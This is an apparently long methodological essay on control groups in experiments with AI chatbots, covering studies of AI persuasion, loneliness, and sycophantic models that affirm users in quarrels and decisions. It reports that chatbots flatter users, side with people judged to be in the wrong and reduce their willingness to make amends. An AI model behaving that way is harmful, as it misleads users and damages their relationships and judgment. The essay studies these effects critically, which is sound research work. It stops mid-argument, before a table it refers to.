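Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with much stronger human persuaders in their 2026 experiments, which included 18,978 conversations. Besides ordinary people, the persuaders included the winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI was more persuasive than the experts even when the experts chose their own issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000. In the last experiment, it was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a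 fundraising firm at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

This is strong evidence about text chat, where experts can't use their voice or face. The canvassers may have been much better on a doorstep, where campaigns usually send them. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are now old models, so the two earlier experiments probably understate the lead a current AI would have over the same people.

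*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some studies find AI at least as persuasive as people while others find the opposite, and attributes much of the variation to context. Part of that context is which human the AI is compared with. A stranger recruited online is a reasonable control for an argument on a discussion site, where most people argue with strangers. An expert is a better control for testing whether AI gives a campaign an ability it couldn't already buy. For advice about a quarrel, a friend is a better control, because that is probably who the user would otherwise have asked. A friend knows things about the user that a stranger doesn't, and will still be around if the advice turns out badly.

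Using only a few experts has the same problem as using only one control topic, because the result depends on those particular experts, no matter how many people each one talks to.

People and AI also differ in how they write. In the debates, GPT-4's instructions limited it to one or two sentences at each stage, and its human opponents wrote more than it did. In the quiz, Claude wrote 70 words per question, five times as many as the humans, despite instructions to write short, casual messages with the occasional typo. The AI did at least as well as the humans in both cases, so length can't be the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues found that Claude's heavier use of words like "completely" could statistically account for about 1.5 points of its lead, but they didn't randomize the wording, and confident words may come with better arguments.

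Limiting an AI to human speed and length tests whether its advantage depends on writing more and faster. The earlier experiment with coached debaters showed that much of it does. But a campaign would have no reason to slow its chatbot down, so the unrestricted AI is the right one for estimating what would happen in practice. I would run both comparisons where possible, because the restricted one alone could make a dangerous system look harmless.

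### Two weeks with a classmate, a chatbot or a journal

Persuasion studies usually test whether AI outdoes people, but with loneliness the worry is more often that AI is a poor substitute for them. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial led by its psychologists Ruo-Ning Li and Elizabeth Dunn with 296 first-term students. For two weeks, some texted a randomly chosen fellow first-year every day. Others texted Sam, a chatbot the researchers built to act like an ideal supportive friend and remember earlier conversations. The rest wrote one sentence each day about their day. Everyone used Discord and filled in a standard loneliness scale at the start and on day 15.

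Only the students who texted another student became less lonely. Compared with journaling, chatting with Sam left students in a less negative mood but no less lonely.

If the trial had compared Sam only with the classmates, the same gap in loneliness could have meant that Sam made people lonelier, that classmates made them less lonely, or some of both. The journal group makes the first explanation unlikely. It also accounts for changes that would have happened anyway, which matters a lot in the first weeks of university, when students may be getting homesick or making friends. The benefit to mood would have been hard to find without the journal group, because comparing Sam with classmates can't show that Sam was better than a solitary task.

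Writing a sentence a day still takes very little time for a control task. Li told Hepburn in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?* that students in both texting groups sent more than ten messages, although the instructions asked for only one a day. So Sam's effect on mood could come from the extra time spent on the task or from the distraction, and a chat with Sam about films might have worked just as well.

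The trial was also fairly small. With about 100 students in each group, a simple comparison of two groups can reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, or somewhat smaller ones after adjusting for loneliness at the start. The trial may therefore have missed a modest benefit from Sam. The headline about a stranger beating a chatbot also depends on a direct test of classmates against Sam, because a significant effect for one and not the other doesn't prove that the two effects differ.

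Why the classmates were effective is less clear. More sympathetic replies don't explain it, because when the researchers had a GPT model rate about 2,000 daily conversations, it rated Sam as far more empathetic than the human partners. But students showed less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Li suspects that people feel less lonely when they can give support as well as receive it. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it by randomly assigning students to give support.

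Another, simpler explanation for the fall in loneliness is that the classmates might become friends. They were at the same university and going through the same thing, and about a third of the pairs exchanged contact details. Pairing students with first-years at a university on another continent would keep the human replies and the chance to help someone, but make the pair much less likely to meet. If loneliness still fell by as much, the prospect of a friend nearby would be a poor explanation.

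After the trial, the chat rooms stayed open for another week. According to Hepburn's interview, 33% of the human pairs carried on, compared with 14% of the students who had Sam and 3% of those with a journal. Part of the gap could arise because either person in a pair can restart the conversation. If each independently had the same 14% chance of writing as a student with Sam, at least one person would have written in 26% of pairs (1 − 0.86²). Some partners wouldn't have answered, so fewer than 26% would have carried on. The comparison therefore still suggests that people preferred a human partner, though probably by less than the raw figures imply.

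### The same reply from a person or an AI

The students presumably knew whether they were texting a classmate or a chatbot, so the trial can't separate the effect of the partner from the effect of the label. Study 2b in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did randomize the label. In that study, 801 people imagined being in one of four conflicts from Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong. They then read either a sycophantic reply that took their side or a reply that said they were at fault. Half were told that a person had written the reply and half that an AI had, though an AI wrote all the replies.

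The sycophantic reply raised people's belief that they were in the right by 1.55 points on a 7-point scale (interval 1.21 to 1.88) and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 1.04 points (0.71 to 1.36). The label made no significant difference to either outcome, or to how much sycophancy affected them, but it did affect what people thought of the adviser. Those who believed a person had written the reply rated its quality 0.64 points higher and trusted the writer's integrity 1.09 points more.

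People who say they trust AI less may still be influenced by it just as much. Cheng and colleagues see this as consistent with Gallegos and colleagues (2026), who found that labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. The result suggests that if participants are told truthfully whether their adviser is an AI or a human, the comparison will partly measure the effect of the label when the outcome is trust, but may measure it much less when the outcome is whether people apologize.

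This conclusion is tentative because the experiment couldn't rule out a moderate effect. Judging from the published intervals, it could reliably detect that the effect of sycophancy differed between labels only if the difference was at least about 0.7 points, nearly half of the effect on feeling in the right. Some participants also may not have believed that a person wrote the replies, which were in a neutral, machine-like style, although the gap in trust shows that many did.

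An AI wrote every reply in Study 2b, so the study covers only the bottom row of the two-by-two design and doesn't show what effect replies from real people would have had. It also doesn't settle what a label does in a live chat, because participants read a finished reply that the label couldn't change. The behavior of the students who were less kind to Sam suggests that a label might change the replies in a live chat.

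People who considered the adviser more objective were also more affected by sycophancy. They could only have formed that opinion after reading a reply, so this isn't a comparison between randomly assigned groups. A reply may have seemed more objective to someone because it convinced them.

### Deceiving people about their partner

Filling all four cells of the two-by-two design requires deceiving some participants into believing that an AI is a person, and others into believing that a person is an AI.

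The harm from the first lie depends heavily on the conversation. In study 2b, the lie concerned a single reply about an imaginary quarrel. Telling a lonely student that Sam was a classmate, and keeping it up for two weeks, would be much worse. The student might confide in Sam, look forward to meeting, and then learn in the debriefing that there was nobody to meet. An experiment on loneliness could easily leave its participants lonelier, and the results would not show it because the harm would come after the final measurement.

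The second lie can invade people's privacy, even though it seems more innocent. Cheng and colleagues cite evidence that people disclose more to AI than to other people. Someone who thinks that only a machine is reading might describe an affair or an illness to a stranger, who will still know about it after the debriefing.

Researchers can often avoid both lies. Liu and colleagues truthfully told quiz takers that their partner could be "another human participant or an AI" and that its input might not be helpful. Salvi and colleagues told debaters after the debate whether their opponent had been a person or an AI. Participants still have to guess during the conversation, and in those debates their guesses differed between conditions. But this is a smaller problem than lying, and people arguing with anonymous accounts online make similar guesses.

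Another honest option is to tell a random half of participants the truth about their partner and leave the other half uncertain. If the partner is an AI, this measures the effect of being told so rather than being left unsure. A law requiring chatbots to identify themselves would produce much the same change, so this design is arguably better than a deceptive one for studying such a law. It can't show what people would do if they firmly believed the AI was human. Where a study needs that belief, deception seems defensible in a short exchange about an invented problem, with a prompt debriefing. I find it hard to think of a question about companionship that would justify weeks of deception.

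### Are strangers a fair yardstick for advice?

A human comparison can also set the standard for the AI's behaviour. Before running their experiments, Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 models affirmed users' past or planned actions, and reported that AI did so 49% more often than people. That number seems to be the average of three figures. On general requests for advice, the models' affirmation rate was 48 percentage points above the human rate of 39%. The models also affirmed 51% of Reddit posters whom the community had judged to be in the wrong, and 47% of people describing harmful acts such as forging a signature.

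In July 2026, Science published *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University. Meng accepted that the experiments had shown that sycophancy affects users, but questioned the human baselines. Meng says, as quoted in Simanaitis's *CONSEQUENCES OF A.I. SYCOPHANCY*, that highly rated online comments and expert responses may not reflect real social life, where people are likely to be sycophantic too.

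In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues agreed that no single human baseline is ideal, because users treat the same AI as an adviser, an editor, an assistant and a neutral outside opinion, and each role calls for a different amount of agreement. They defended using third parties with no stake in the conflict because people often see AI as neutral and objective. They had also found similar results with judgments from online crowdworkers. They said it was an open question whether the judgments of friends and relatives would be more or less like the AI's.

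Both sides have a point, but their disagreement doesn't affect the findings of the experiments, which compared a sycophantic AI with a less sycophantic one. Flattery that makes people less willing to apologize does so whether or not their friends also flatter them. The claim that AI is more sycophantic than people, however, depends on which people it is compared with. If friends affirmed 70% of general requests for advice, the models' 48-point lead over strangers would become a 17-point lead over friends. If friends affirmed 20%, perhaps because they had heard the other side of the story, the lead would be 67 points.

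The Reddit baseline is also artificially low. People affirmed the posters in 0% of cases because the researchers selected posts on which the community's verdict went against the poster. Any AI that ever took a poster's side would exceed that rate, and so would most individual human readers, since even a clear verdict usually has dissenters. If a fresh group of strangers took the poster's side 15% of the time, the gap would be 36 points instead of 51. That would still be large, and the similar results with crowdworkers make it unlikely that selection explains most of the gap.

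Meng's objection would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could recruit people in the middle of a quarrel, randomly assign them to describe it to a chatbot or to a friend of their choice, and later ask whether they had apologized. This would show how AI affects people who would otherwise have asked a friend, and the comparison would include any friends who flatter more than the chatbot does. Participants would have to name the friend before assignment, because otherwise those with nobody to ask would drop out of only the friend group.

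## A different version of the same AI

Replacing an AI with a person changes the speed, length and label of the replies along with their content. Researchers can avoid most of this with an alternative-AI control, usually an altered copy of the same AI. The estimand is then

E[Y(AI with the behaviour)] − E[Y(AI without it)]

Suppose Ruth has fallen out with her brother because she left him off a guest list. In an experiment, some people in her position describe their quarrel to a version of a chatbot that takes their side, and others to a version that doesn't. If the two versions differ in only one behaviour, that behaviour caused any difference in the results. But the comparison would miss any harm that both versions do. For example, describing a quarrel to any chatbot might make people less willing to apologize, because they feel they have already dealt with the quarrel.

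Researchers also have to decide what the AI should do instead of taking Ruth's side. A default version is the model as its maker supplies it. A neutral version has instructions not to take sides, and an opposing version has instructions to argue against the user. A company deciding whether to make its chatbot more flattering should compare the new version with the default. A regulator who wants to know whether flattery itself does harm needs a neutral version. An opposing version gives the largest contrast, which makes an effect easier to detect, but the effect could come from the flattery, the opposition, or both.

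### Told they were right or told they were wrong

Cheng and colleagues used opposing versions of the same AI in their experiments on sycophancy. Besides the study that varied the human and AI labels, they ran one with imagined quarrels (study 2a) and one with real ones (study 3).

Study 2a had 804 participants and used the same four Reddit conflicts as the label study. Cheng and colleagues had chosen posts where GPT-4o's replies sided with the writer but other Reddit users didn't. They used those replies as the sycophantic ones, then had GPT-4o rewrite them in the same style to argue that the writer was in the wrong.

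In study 3, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with GPT-4o for eight turns. One version had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The remaining instructions were the same and required both versions to be polite and empathic and not to suggest an action, such as apologizing, unless the user asked about it.

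The table gives the effect of the affirming version compared with the critical one, in points on seven-point scales, with 95% intervals.

| | Study 2a (imagined) | Study 3 (real) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

Judging from the intervals, the effects in study 3 are about 0.6 and 0.3 standard deviations. They are good evidence that the side an AI takes matters. But as with the chatbots that argued for rival candidates, the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from each version.

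The published percentages imply that people rated themselves at about 5.2 after talking with the affirming version and 4.2 after the critical one. Nobody talked with a neutral version, so any of these would fit the data:

| Average rating if the AI had been neutral | Effect of affirmation | Effect of criticism |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | +1.0 | 0 |
| 4.7 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 5.2 | 0 | −1.0 |

In the last case, making a flattering chatbot neutral would leave its users just as sure of themselves as before, and only a critical one would change their minds. The neutral average could also fall outside this range. If criticism made some people defend themselves more stubbornly, the average with a neutral AI might have been 4.0, and affirmation would have a larger effect than the study reported.

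"Sycophantic" and "non-sycophantic" are awkward names for the two versions in study 3, because the researchers asked for ambiguous conflicts, in which reasonable people could support either side. Some participants had presumably behaved well, so for them the affirming version was correct and the critical version was wrong for eight turns.

The same control also makes participants' ratings of the AI hard to interpret. Participants in study 3 rated the affirming version's replies 0.46 points higher in quality and were 0.61 points more willing to use it again. This might show that people like flattery, or only that they dislike hearing that their behaviour was morally unacceptable. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this more directly by having 500 people talk briefly with unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging AIs, then choose one to continue with. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6%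 of them, even though they could have avoided criticism by choosing the neutral one. The published test statistic implies that about 25% and 20% chose the other two.

### Can a reply be neutral?

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group, and explain that people often interpreted "neutral" replies as implicitly affirming. If Ruth writes that she did nothing wrong and asks how to word a message to her brother, an AI that only suggests a wording seems to accept her account.

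In a study by Cheng and colleagues, two trained annotators sorted AI replies into disapproving, openly affirming, implicitly affirming and neutral. They agreed on only 49% of the replies, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.31 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Most of the disagreements were over whether a reply was neutral or implicitly affirming. On the simpler choice between disapproving and openly affirming, they agreed 84% of the time, with a kappa of 0.67.

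Even so, this is a weak reason for leaving the group out. If neutral replies affect people as affirmation does, a neutral group would have ended up near 5.2, and the study would have shown that criticism caused most of the gap. If the group had ended up near 4.2, the ambiguity would have been harmless. How hard a reply is to label is also a poor guide to how it affects the person who receives it.

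A better objection is that "neutral" has several meanings. An AI can say nothing about who was right, give both sides equal space, or give whatever verdict the facts support. These replies differ most when the facts clearly favor one side. If Ruth told her brother that the party was cancelled and then held it without him, giving her side equal space is already rather flattering. The third meaning fits the definition of sycophancy best, but someone has to decide what the facts support. In study 2a, the researchers could use the verdict of other Reddit users, so the critical replies are arguably the accurate ones. In study 3, they had only the participant's side of an ambiguous story.

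Researchers should therefore say what they mean by "neutral" and ideally publish some of the AI's replies. For a private quarrel, an AI that sets out both sides seems the most sensible control, because nobody can check the facts.

A neutral version still wouldn't test another suggestion by Cheng and colleagues, that uncritical affirmation may leave users worse off than if they had never asked for advice. Everyone in their experiments received advice, so they would have needed another group that described a quarrel and then answered the final questions without getting a reply. This would have been easy to add to study 3, because all the participants wrote a short account of their quarrel before the chat began, and a random third could have skipped the chat. If that group had rated themselves at 5.2, the affirming AI would have made users no surer of themselves than writing the account alone.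 Whether users were better or worse off would also depend on what happened with the other person afterwards, which none of these ratings measure.

### Three weeks with a neutral AI

Ibrahim and colleagues, including two researchers from the earlier experiments, added the control those experiments lacked. Their three-week trial had sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of GPT-4o, as well as a group with no AI. They chose the neutral version as the main comparison to separate the effect of active affirmation from the effect of not being challenged.

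Telling a model to be neutral may not be enough, because language models tend to side with the user anyway. The neutral version therefore worked in two steps:

1. GPT-4o wrote a reply under instructions that said nothing about which stance to take.
2. A second call to a language model removed any remaining validating or affirming language before the participant saw the reply.

The challenging version used the same instructions as the neutral one, plus a hidden exchange in which a user had supposedly asked the model to point out flaws and contradictions in their reasoning.

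Participants discussed personal topics, such as relationships and habits. The table compares the sycophantic version with the neutral one, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for asking close friends and family over the AI | −0.19 | 0.034 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | −0.20 | 0.022 |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | 0.295 |
| Intellectual humility | +0.01 | 0.861 |
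| Rating oneself above the average person | +0.06 | 0.263 |
| Time spent with others | −0.03 | 0.719 |

These effects are small. On seven-point scales, the preference for close friends and family over the AI was 0.37 points weaker with the sycophantic version, and average satisfaction with social interactions was 5.51 instead of 5.70. Ibrahim and colleagues also designed the trial to make the versions differ as much as possible. They suggested topics involving doubtful plans, such as refusing to help somebody or neglecting sleep, where agreement could do harm. In ordinary use, a flattering AI and a neutral one would probably give similar replies more often.

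Using two alternative versions as controls shows how the choice of control can change a finding. After their conversations, people with the sycophantic AI felt more certain of their views than people with the challenging AI, but not significantly more certain than people with the neutral AI. If the challenging AI had been the only control, the trial could have reported that sycophancy makes people more certain, when the difference may have come largely from the challenging AI making people less certain.

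A separate experiment by the same team gives a reason to suspect that criticism also produced some of the 1.03-point gap in study 3. After a single conversation about a conflict, 1,099 people showed no sign that a sycophantic AI made them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral one did. If they were split into two equal groups, the experiment could reliably detect differences as small as about 0.17 standard deviations. But it can't show how much of the gap came from criticism, because blaming someone else is a different outcome from feeling in the right, and the two teams used different instructions.

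The title of Ibrahim and colleagues' article says that sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel "less satisfying over time", but the comparison with the neutral version doesn't establish that. The sycophantic AI lowered satisfaction if people with no AI would have averaged 5.70, but if they would have averaged 5.51, it had no effect and the neutral AI raised satisfaction. The main article reports no results for the no-AI group, and data from that group may not settle the question. The researchers tracked satisfaction and the preference for human advice during the three weeks, but the no-AI group answered only the first and last surveys. The researchers also asked the AI groups about their assigned chatbot, which people without one can't rate. A no-AI group should answer every survey that makes sense without an AI.

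### A default that already flatters

The default model needs no changes, so it is the easiest control to build. It is also the most realistic, but it may already show the behaviour being studied. When Cheng and colleagues had ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5 continue conversations from study 3, both endorsed users' actions at rates close to those of the affirming version. If they had used either model as the control, they would probably have found only a small effect and might have concluded that sycophancy is harmless.

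Study 2a comes closer to testing the default, because its sycophantic replies were GPT-4o's own. But the researchers selected posts where GPT-4o took the writer's side. The models tested took the writer's side on about half of all the posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong. If that rate held for GPT-4o, replacing its default replies with the community's verdict would change only about half of them, and the average effect on feeling in the right would be closer to 1 point than 2.

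Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, found that an AI's default version did no better than deliberately agreeable versions. They start with a mathematical argument that doesn't assume users are gullible. Suppose somebody believes hypothesis h and treats each example from an AI as a fair sample of the world. If the AI draws its examples from the true distribution, p(example | truth), the person's beliefs move towards the truth. If it draws them from p(example | h), the examples one would expect if h were right, each one makes the person surer of h. Averaged over many people with different guesses, the probability they give each hypothesis doesn't change, so people become more confident but learn nothing as a group.

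To test this, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people try to discover a rule about sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2, 4, 6. All three numbers had to be even, but many people in such tasks first guess something narrower, such as numbers that rise by two. In each of three rounds, participants saw a set of numbers, stated a guess and rated how likely it was to be right. Later sets came from one of five versions of a GPT-5.1 chatbot.

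| Version of the AI | People who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Default | 5.9% |
| Chose examples that fitted the person's guess | 8.4% |
| Flattered the person | 11.8% |
| Chose examples that contradicted the guess | 14.1% |
| Gave random even numbers | 29.5% |

The flattering version therefore looks 5.9 percentage points better than the default, 2.3 points worse than the contradicting version and 17.7 points worse than random numbers. With about 100 people in each group, only the last difference is too large for chance to explain easily. A researcher who used only the default as a control could have reported that flattery does not harm reasoning, and might even have wondered whether it helps.

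Confidence changed as the theory predicted. On a 100-point scale, it rose by 5.4 points with the default version and by 9.5 with examples that fit the guess, but fell by 20.6 with examples that contradicted it and by 56.8 with random numbers.

Batista and Griffiths report that the default was statistically equivalent to the version that chose fitting examples. For finding the rule, this is a weak claim, because they counted any difference of less than 11.9 percentage points as equivalent. A version that helped 17% of people find the rule would have counted as equivalent to the default, despite nearly three times the success rate. They did not run this test for the flattering version. The gap between the default and random numbers is much firmer, at 23.6 points (interval 13.2 to 34.0). More people left the random group before giving a final rating (16.1%, compared with 1.8% of those who saw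 fitting examples). If the same share gave no final rule and all of them would have got it wrong, the random group's success rate would fall only from 29.5% to about 25%.

The task also makes "neutral" easy to define. Because the rule is known, an unbiased AI is one that samples from all the sets that obey it, whereas nobody can sample the facts of Ruth's quarrel this way.

The default is still a reasonable control for a company testing a change to its product. But a study that uses it should record the exact model version, because the next update may behave differently, and measure how sycophantic that version is. Otherwise, a reader who sees "no effect compared with the standard chatbot" can't tell whether sycophancy is harmless or both groups received it.

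### What else the instructions change

Researchers create most alternative versions by changing a few sentences of instructions, which may change more of the model's behavior than they intended. A chatbot told to agree with users may also write longer replies, sound warmer or get more facts wrong. In the British persuasion experiments, telling GPT-4o to concentrate on facts made its claims less accurate.

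A manipulation check tests whether the versions differed as planned. Cheng and colleagues measured how often each version endorsed the user's actions at each turn. Ibrahim and colleagues tested their versions before the trial, had a language model rate a sample of the conversations, and asked participants how much their AI had validated or challenged them. Researchers should also check that the versions were otherwise alike, which is harder because there is no complete list of the ways they could differ.

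*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to measure part of that list. People read conversations between a user and a chatbot, then rate the chatbot on eight items. The items fall into three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery) and excitement about the conversation. In one of the paper's studies, 291 people rated chatbots instructed either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge them.

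| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Told to agree and flatter | Told to challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | 4.46 | 2.70 |
| Obsequiousness | 3.82 | 2.17 |
| Excitement | 3.93 | 3.51 |

All three differences were significant. Researchers who use these chatbots in an experiment can't attribute the results to agreement alone, because the agreeable chatbot was also more enthusiastic. Readers put more trust in the more excited chatbots and had a stronger intention to use them, but they put less trust in the more obsequious ones. These are only correlations, but they suggest that different parts of sycophancy could affect the same outcome in opposite directions.

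In pilot work, researchers could revise the instructions until the two versions differ on agreement and match on the other two scores. This is safer than adjusting afterwards for participants' ratings, because the treatment affects those ratings. One limit of the scale is that its raters were onlookers, and people may find flattery harder to notice when they are the ones receiving it. The scale also has no score that means "neutral", so an AI that says nothing about the user's views and one that agrees with half of them could both score in the middle.

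Language models can apply the scale to thousands of conversations, but they seem to exaggerate differences. Human readers' excitement ratings for the two kinds of chatbot differed by 0.42 points, while GPT-4's differed by 2.16 points in the larger collection that the human-rated conversations came from. An automated check can show which version sounded more excited, but people should rate at least a sample to find out how noticeable the difference was.

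Warmth is the most obvious rival explanation in studies of sycophancy. Rehani and colleagues found that readers saw more empathy in the chatbots they rated as more sycophantic, and a program that strips affirming language from a reply could easily remove sympathy too. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 391 people discussed a personal problem with either the sycophantic or the neutral AI. The two groups rated their AIs about equally for information, but those with the sycophantic AI reported 0.54 standard deviations more emotional support. Some of that difference may come from the AI agreeing with them and some from kinder wording.

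Study 2a varied warmth separately from affirmation by giving both affirming and critical replies in either a warm, friendly style or a neutral, machine-like one. The style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship, and affirmation had about the same effect with both styles. Warmth therefore probably doesn't explain those two results, although it could still matter for outcomes such as loneliness.

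Another difference remained in study 3. The critical version often mentioned how the other person in the quarrel might see things, while the affirming version did so in fewer than 10% of its replies. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this may be one way sycophancy makes people less willing to make amends. If so, an AI that told Ruth she was within her rights might do less harm if it also explained why her brother felt hurt. Testing this would take four groups, one for each combination of affirming the user or not and including the other person's point of view or not.

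*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind trial of personalized AI, unintentionally provides an example of instructions having an effect of their own. For five days, 992 people talked daily with a chatbot about relationships. One group's chatbot had summaries of their earlier conversations, another's had a summary of a long survey they had filled in, and the control group's had no personal information. People rated the personalized versions as 0.67 and 0.79 standard deviations more personalized than the control, so the manipulation check succeeded.

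After the first conversation, people with either personalized version were less inclined to follow its advice than the control group, by 0.34 points in the memory group and 0.39 in the survey group. On that first day, the memory group's chatbot had no earlier conversations to draw on, so it differed from the control only in having instructions on how to personalize. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know its user too soon may feel intrusive, but they acknowledge in a footnote that these instructions may explain the gap.

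For that one day, the memory group was a better control than the official one because it had the instructions but not the survey information. Relative to that group, having the survey information lowered people's inclination to follow advice by only 0.05 points. Later studies could create a similar control by giving the control group's chatbot the full instructions and an empty file.

Many of the trial's other changes happened in all three groups. People felt closer to the chatbot each day and found it more useful, whether or not it was personalized. Akbulut and colleagues attribute this to repeated use, which is plausible for opinions about the chatbot itself. They also report that people in the control and memory groups became less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice, and suggest that conversations with AI may affect relationships between people. But a week of thinking about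 relationship problems and answering surveys about them might have had the same effect. Because every group used AI, the trial can't separate these two explanations.

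## One question, several baselines: does sycophantic AI make people more extreme?

An AI that keeps telling people they are right seems likely to push them towards more extreme views and choices. Most experiments on this compare AIs with each other. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering AI with a critical one, Ibrahim and colleagues mainly compared it with a neutral one, and Batista and Griffiths found that a default AI did no better than agreeable ones. Two other papers also had a control group that got no advice on the subject, and their conclusions seem to conflict. One reports that sycophantic AI makes attitudes more extreme, while the other reports that talking to a chatbot makes choices less extreme, even though the chatbot is sycophantic.

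### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

The second result comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), an experiment with 1,510 Americans in March 2026. Conlon and Schwardmann took thirty decisions from an earlier economics paper, which left them little freedom to pick ones that would give a particular answer. In one, people chose how much of $3 to send to a stranger. In others, they split money between savings and a fund, estimated a tax bill, or chose how many dull counting jobs to do for pay. Real money was at stake in 24 of the thirty decisions.

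Each participant made ten decisions in random order. They read about the decision, answered two comprehension questions and said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". A random draw then determined what happened before the final choice:

- no chat, so they went straight to the choice
- a chat with a baseline chatbot, whose instructions imitated the style of products such as ChatGPT
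- a chat with a more sycophantic chatbot, which had the same instructions plus a sentence telling it to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

Each participant went through every condition three or four times. Chats lasted 2.5 to 4 minutes and used either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. Each chat opened with an editable, pre-written message that told the chatbot which way the participant was leaning.

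Conlon and Schwardmann define polarization as a gap:

polarization = average choice of people leaning up − average choice of people leaning down

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who lean towards sending a lot send $1.70 on average and the others send $0.50, a gap of $1.20. If the averages after a chat are $1.60 and $0.60, the gap is $1.00, so the chat has reduced polarization by 20 cents. If the chat had instead made everybody send 20 cents more, polarization wouldn't have changed. To combine thirty different decisions, the researchers divide each one by the standard deviation of choices in the no-chat condition. Splitting people by their leaning is safe here because they stated it before the random draw.

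The baseline chatbot was itself sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the experiment's opening messages to 54 other models and found that about two thirds were less sycophantic than their baseline. The baseline is therefore a reasonable stand-in for an ordinary chatbot of early 2026, though perhaps slightly more sycophantic than is typical.

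### One experiment with three possible headlines

The table gives the gap in each condition, in standard deviations. The intervals follow from the published standard errors.

| Condition | Gap between the two leanings | Change from no chat (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No chat | 1.028 | – |
| Baseline chatbot | 0.812 | −0.216 (−0.285 to −0.147) |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 0.995 | −0.033 (−0.104 to 0.038) |

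With the baseline chatbot, both sides moved towards the middle. People leaning up chose 0.113 lower than without a chat, and people leaning down chose 0.103 higher. With the more sycophantic chatbot, neither side moved much.

The effect of the extra sycophancy is the difference between the two chatbots:

−0.033 − (−0.216) = +0.183

The no-chat condition cancels out of this calculation, so a study with only the two chatbots would also have found that sycophancy polarizes people, widening the gap by 23% (p < 0.001). A study comparing only the baseline chatbot with no chat would have reported that AI reduces polarization, and one comparing only the more sycophantic chatbot with no chat would have found no clear effect. All three reports would be true, but it would be false to say that sycophancy reduces polarization. That mistake is easy to make when summarizing a paper about a sycophantic AI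 that reduced polarization.

The experiment had no even-handed chatbot, so we can only roughly estimate how the baseline chatbot's own sycophancy affected polarization. Raising the share of supportive considerations from 62% to 77.3% increased polarization by 0.183, or about 0.012 per percentage point. If the same rate held down to 50%, an even-handed chatbot would have reduced polarization by about 0.36 compared with no chat. The baseline chatbot would then have increased polarization by about 0.14 compared with an even-handed one, but reduced it compared with no chat. This estimate relies on a straight line through two points, and the chatbots also differed in how much they flattered people. But a line that Conlon and Schwardmann fitted across all the decisions has a similar slope (0.011).

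The size of the reduction also depends on how three yes-or-no decisions, out of thirty decisions in total, are measured. Someone who leans towards "yes" can only stay there or switch to "no", so anything that makes choices more erratic will bring the two sides closer together. When the researchers replaced these choices with people's certainty that "yes" was right, the overall effect shrank from −0.207 to −0.134 (both figures adjust for differences between people and decisions). The reduction is still clear, but about a third of the original estimate came from how these three decisions were measured.

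The individual decisions support the general result. The estimate was negative for 25 of the 30 decisions, and 10 of those estimates were significant at the lenient 10% level. The only significant increase was in how much people would pay for two bags of coffee. That could easily be chance, since 30 tests at that level should produce about three false positives.

### What the experts predicted

Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields to predict the result. Most (84.7%) correctly expected the chatbot to be sycophantic. 82.3% expected a sycophantic chatbot to increase polarization in these decisions, and only 10% expected a reduction at least as large as the one the experiment found.

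The experts were mostly wrong about the effect of chatting with a sycophantic AI compared with not chatting. They still had reason to worry about sycophancy, because adding more of it did push people apart. They seem to have underestimated how much useful advice a flattering chatbot still gives. Only six of the 249 predicted both that the chatbot would reduce polarization and that sycophancy would work against the reduction. Most of the others who expected a reduction thought that flattery would backfire, which it didn't.

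The survey described the experiment, so the experts couldn't assume just any comparison. But much of the earlier research on sycophancy compared one AI with another, and some experts may have applied its findings to a question that compared AI with no AI. The respondents were also volunteers recruited through three academic mailing lists, so the 82.3% figure may not represent researchers in general.

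### Three minutes to think

People in the no-chat condition went straight to their final choice, while the others spent about three more minutes on the decision. Perhaps the extra time to think, rather than the chatbot, made them less attached to their first impressions.

Conlon and Schwardmann reject this explanation for two reasons. The more sycophantic chatbot had the same time limits but reduced polarization much less, so the content of the chat must matter. The effect was also no larger for decisions that people spent longer on.

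The argument from content is convincing, but it doesn't show that time contributes nothing. The effect of a chat is the effect of the extra time plus the effect of what the chatbot writes. Comparing the two chatbots cancels out the effect of time, whatever it is. Each row of this table fits the published results equally well.

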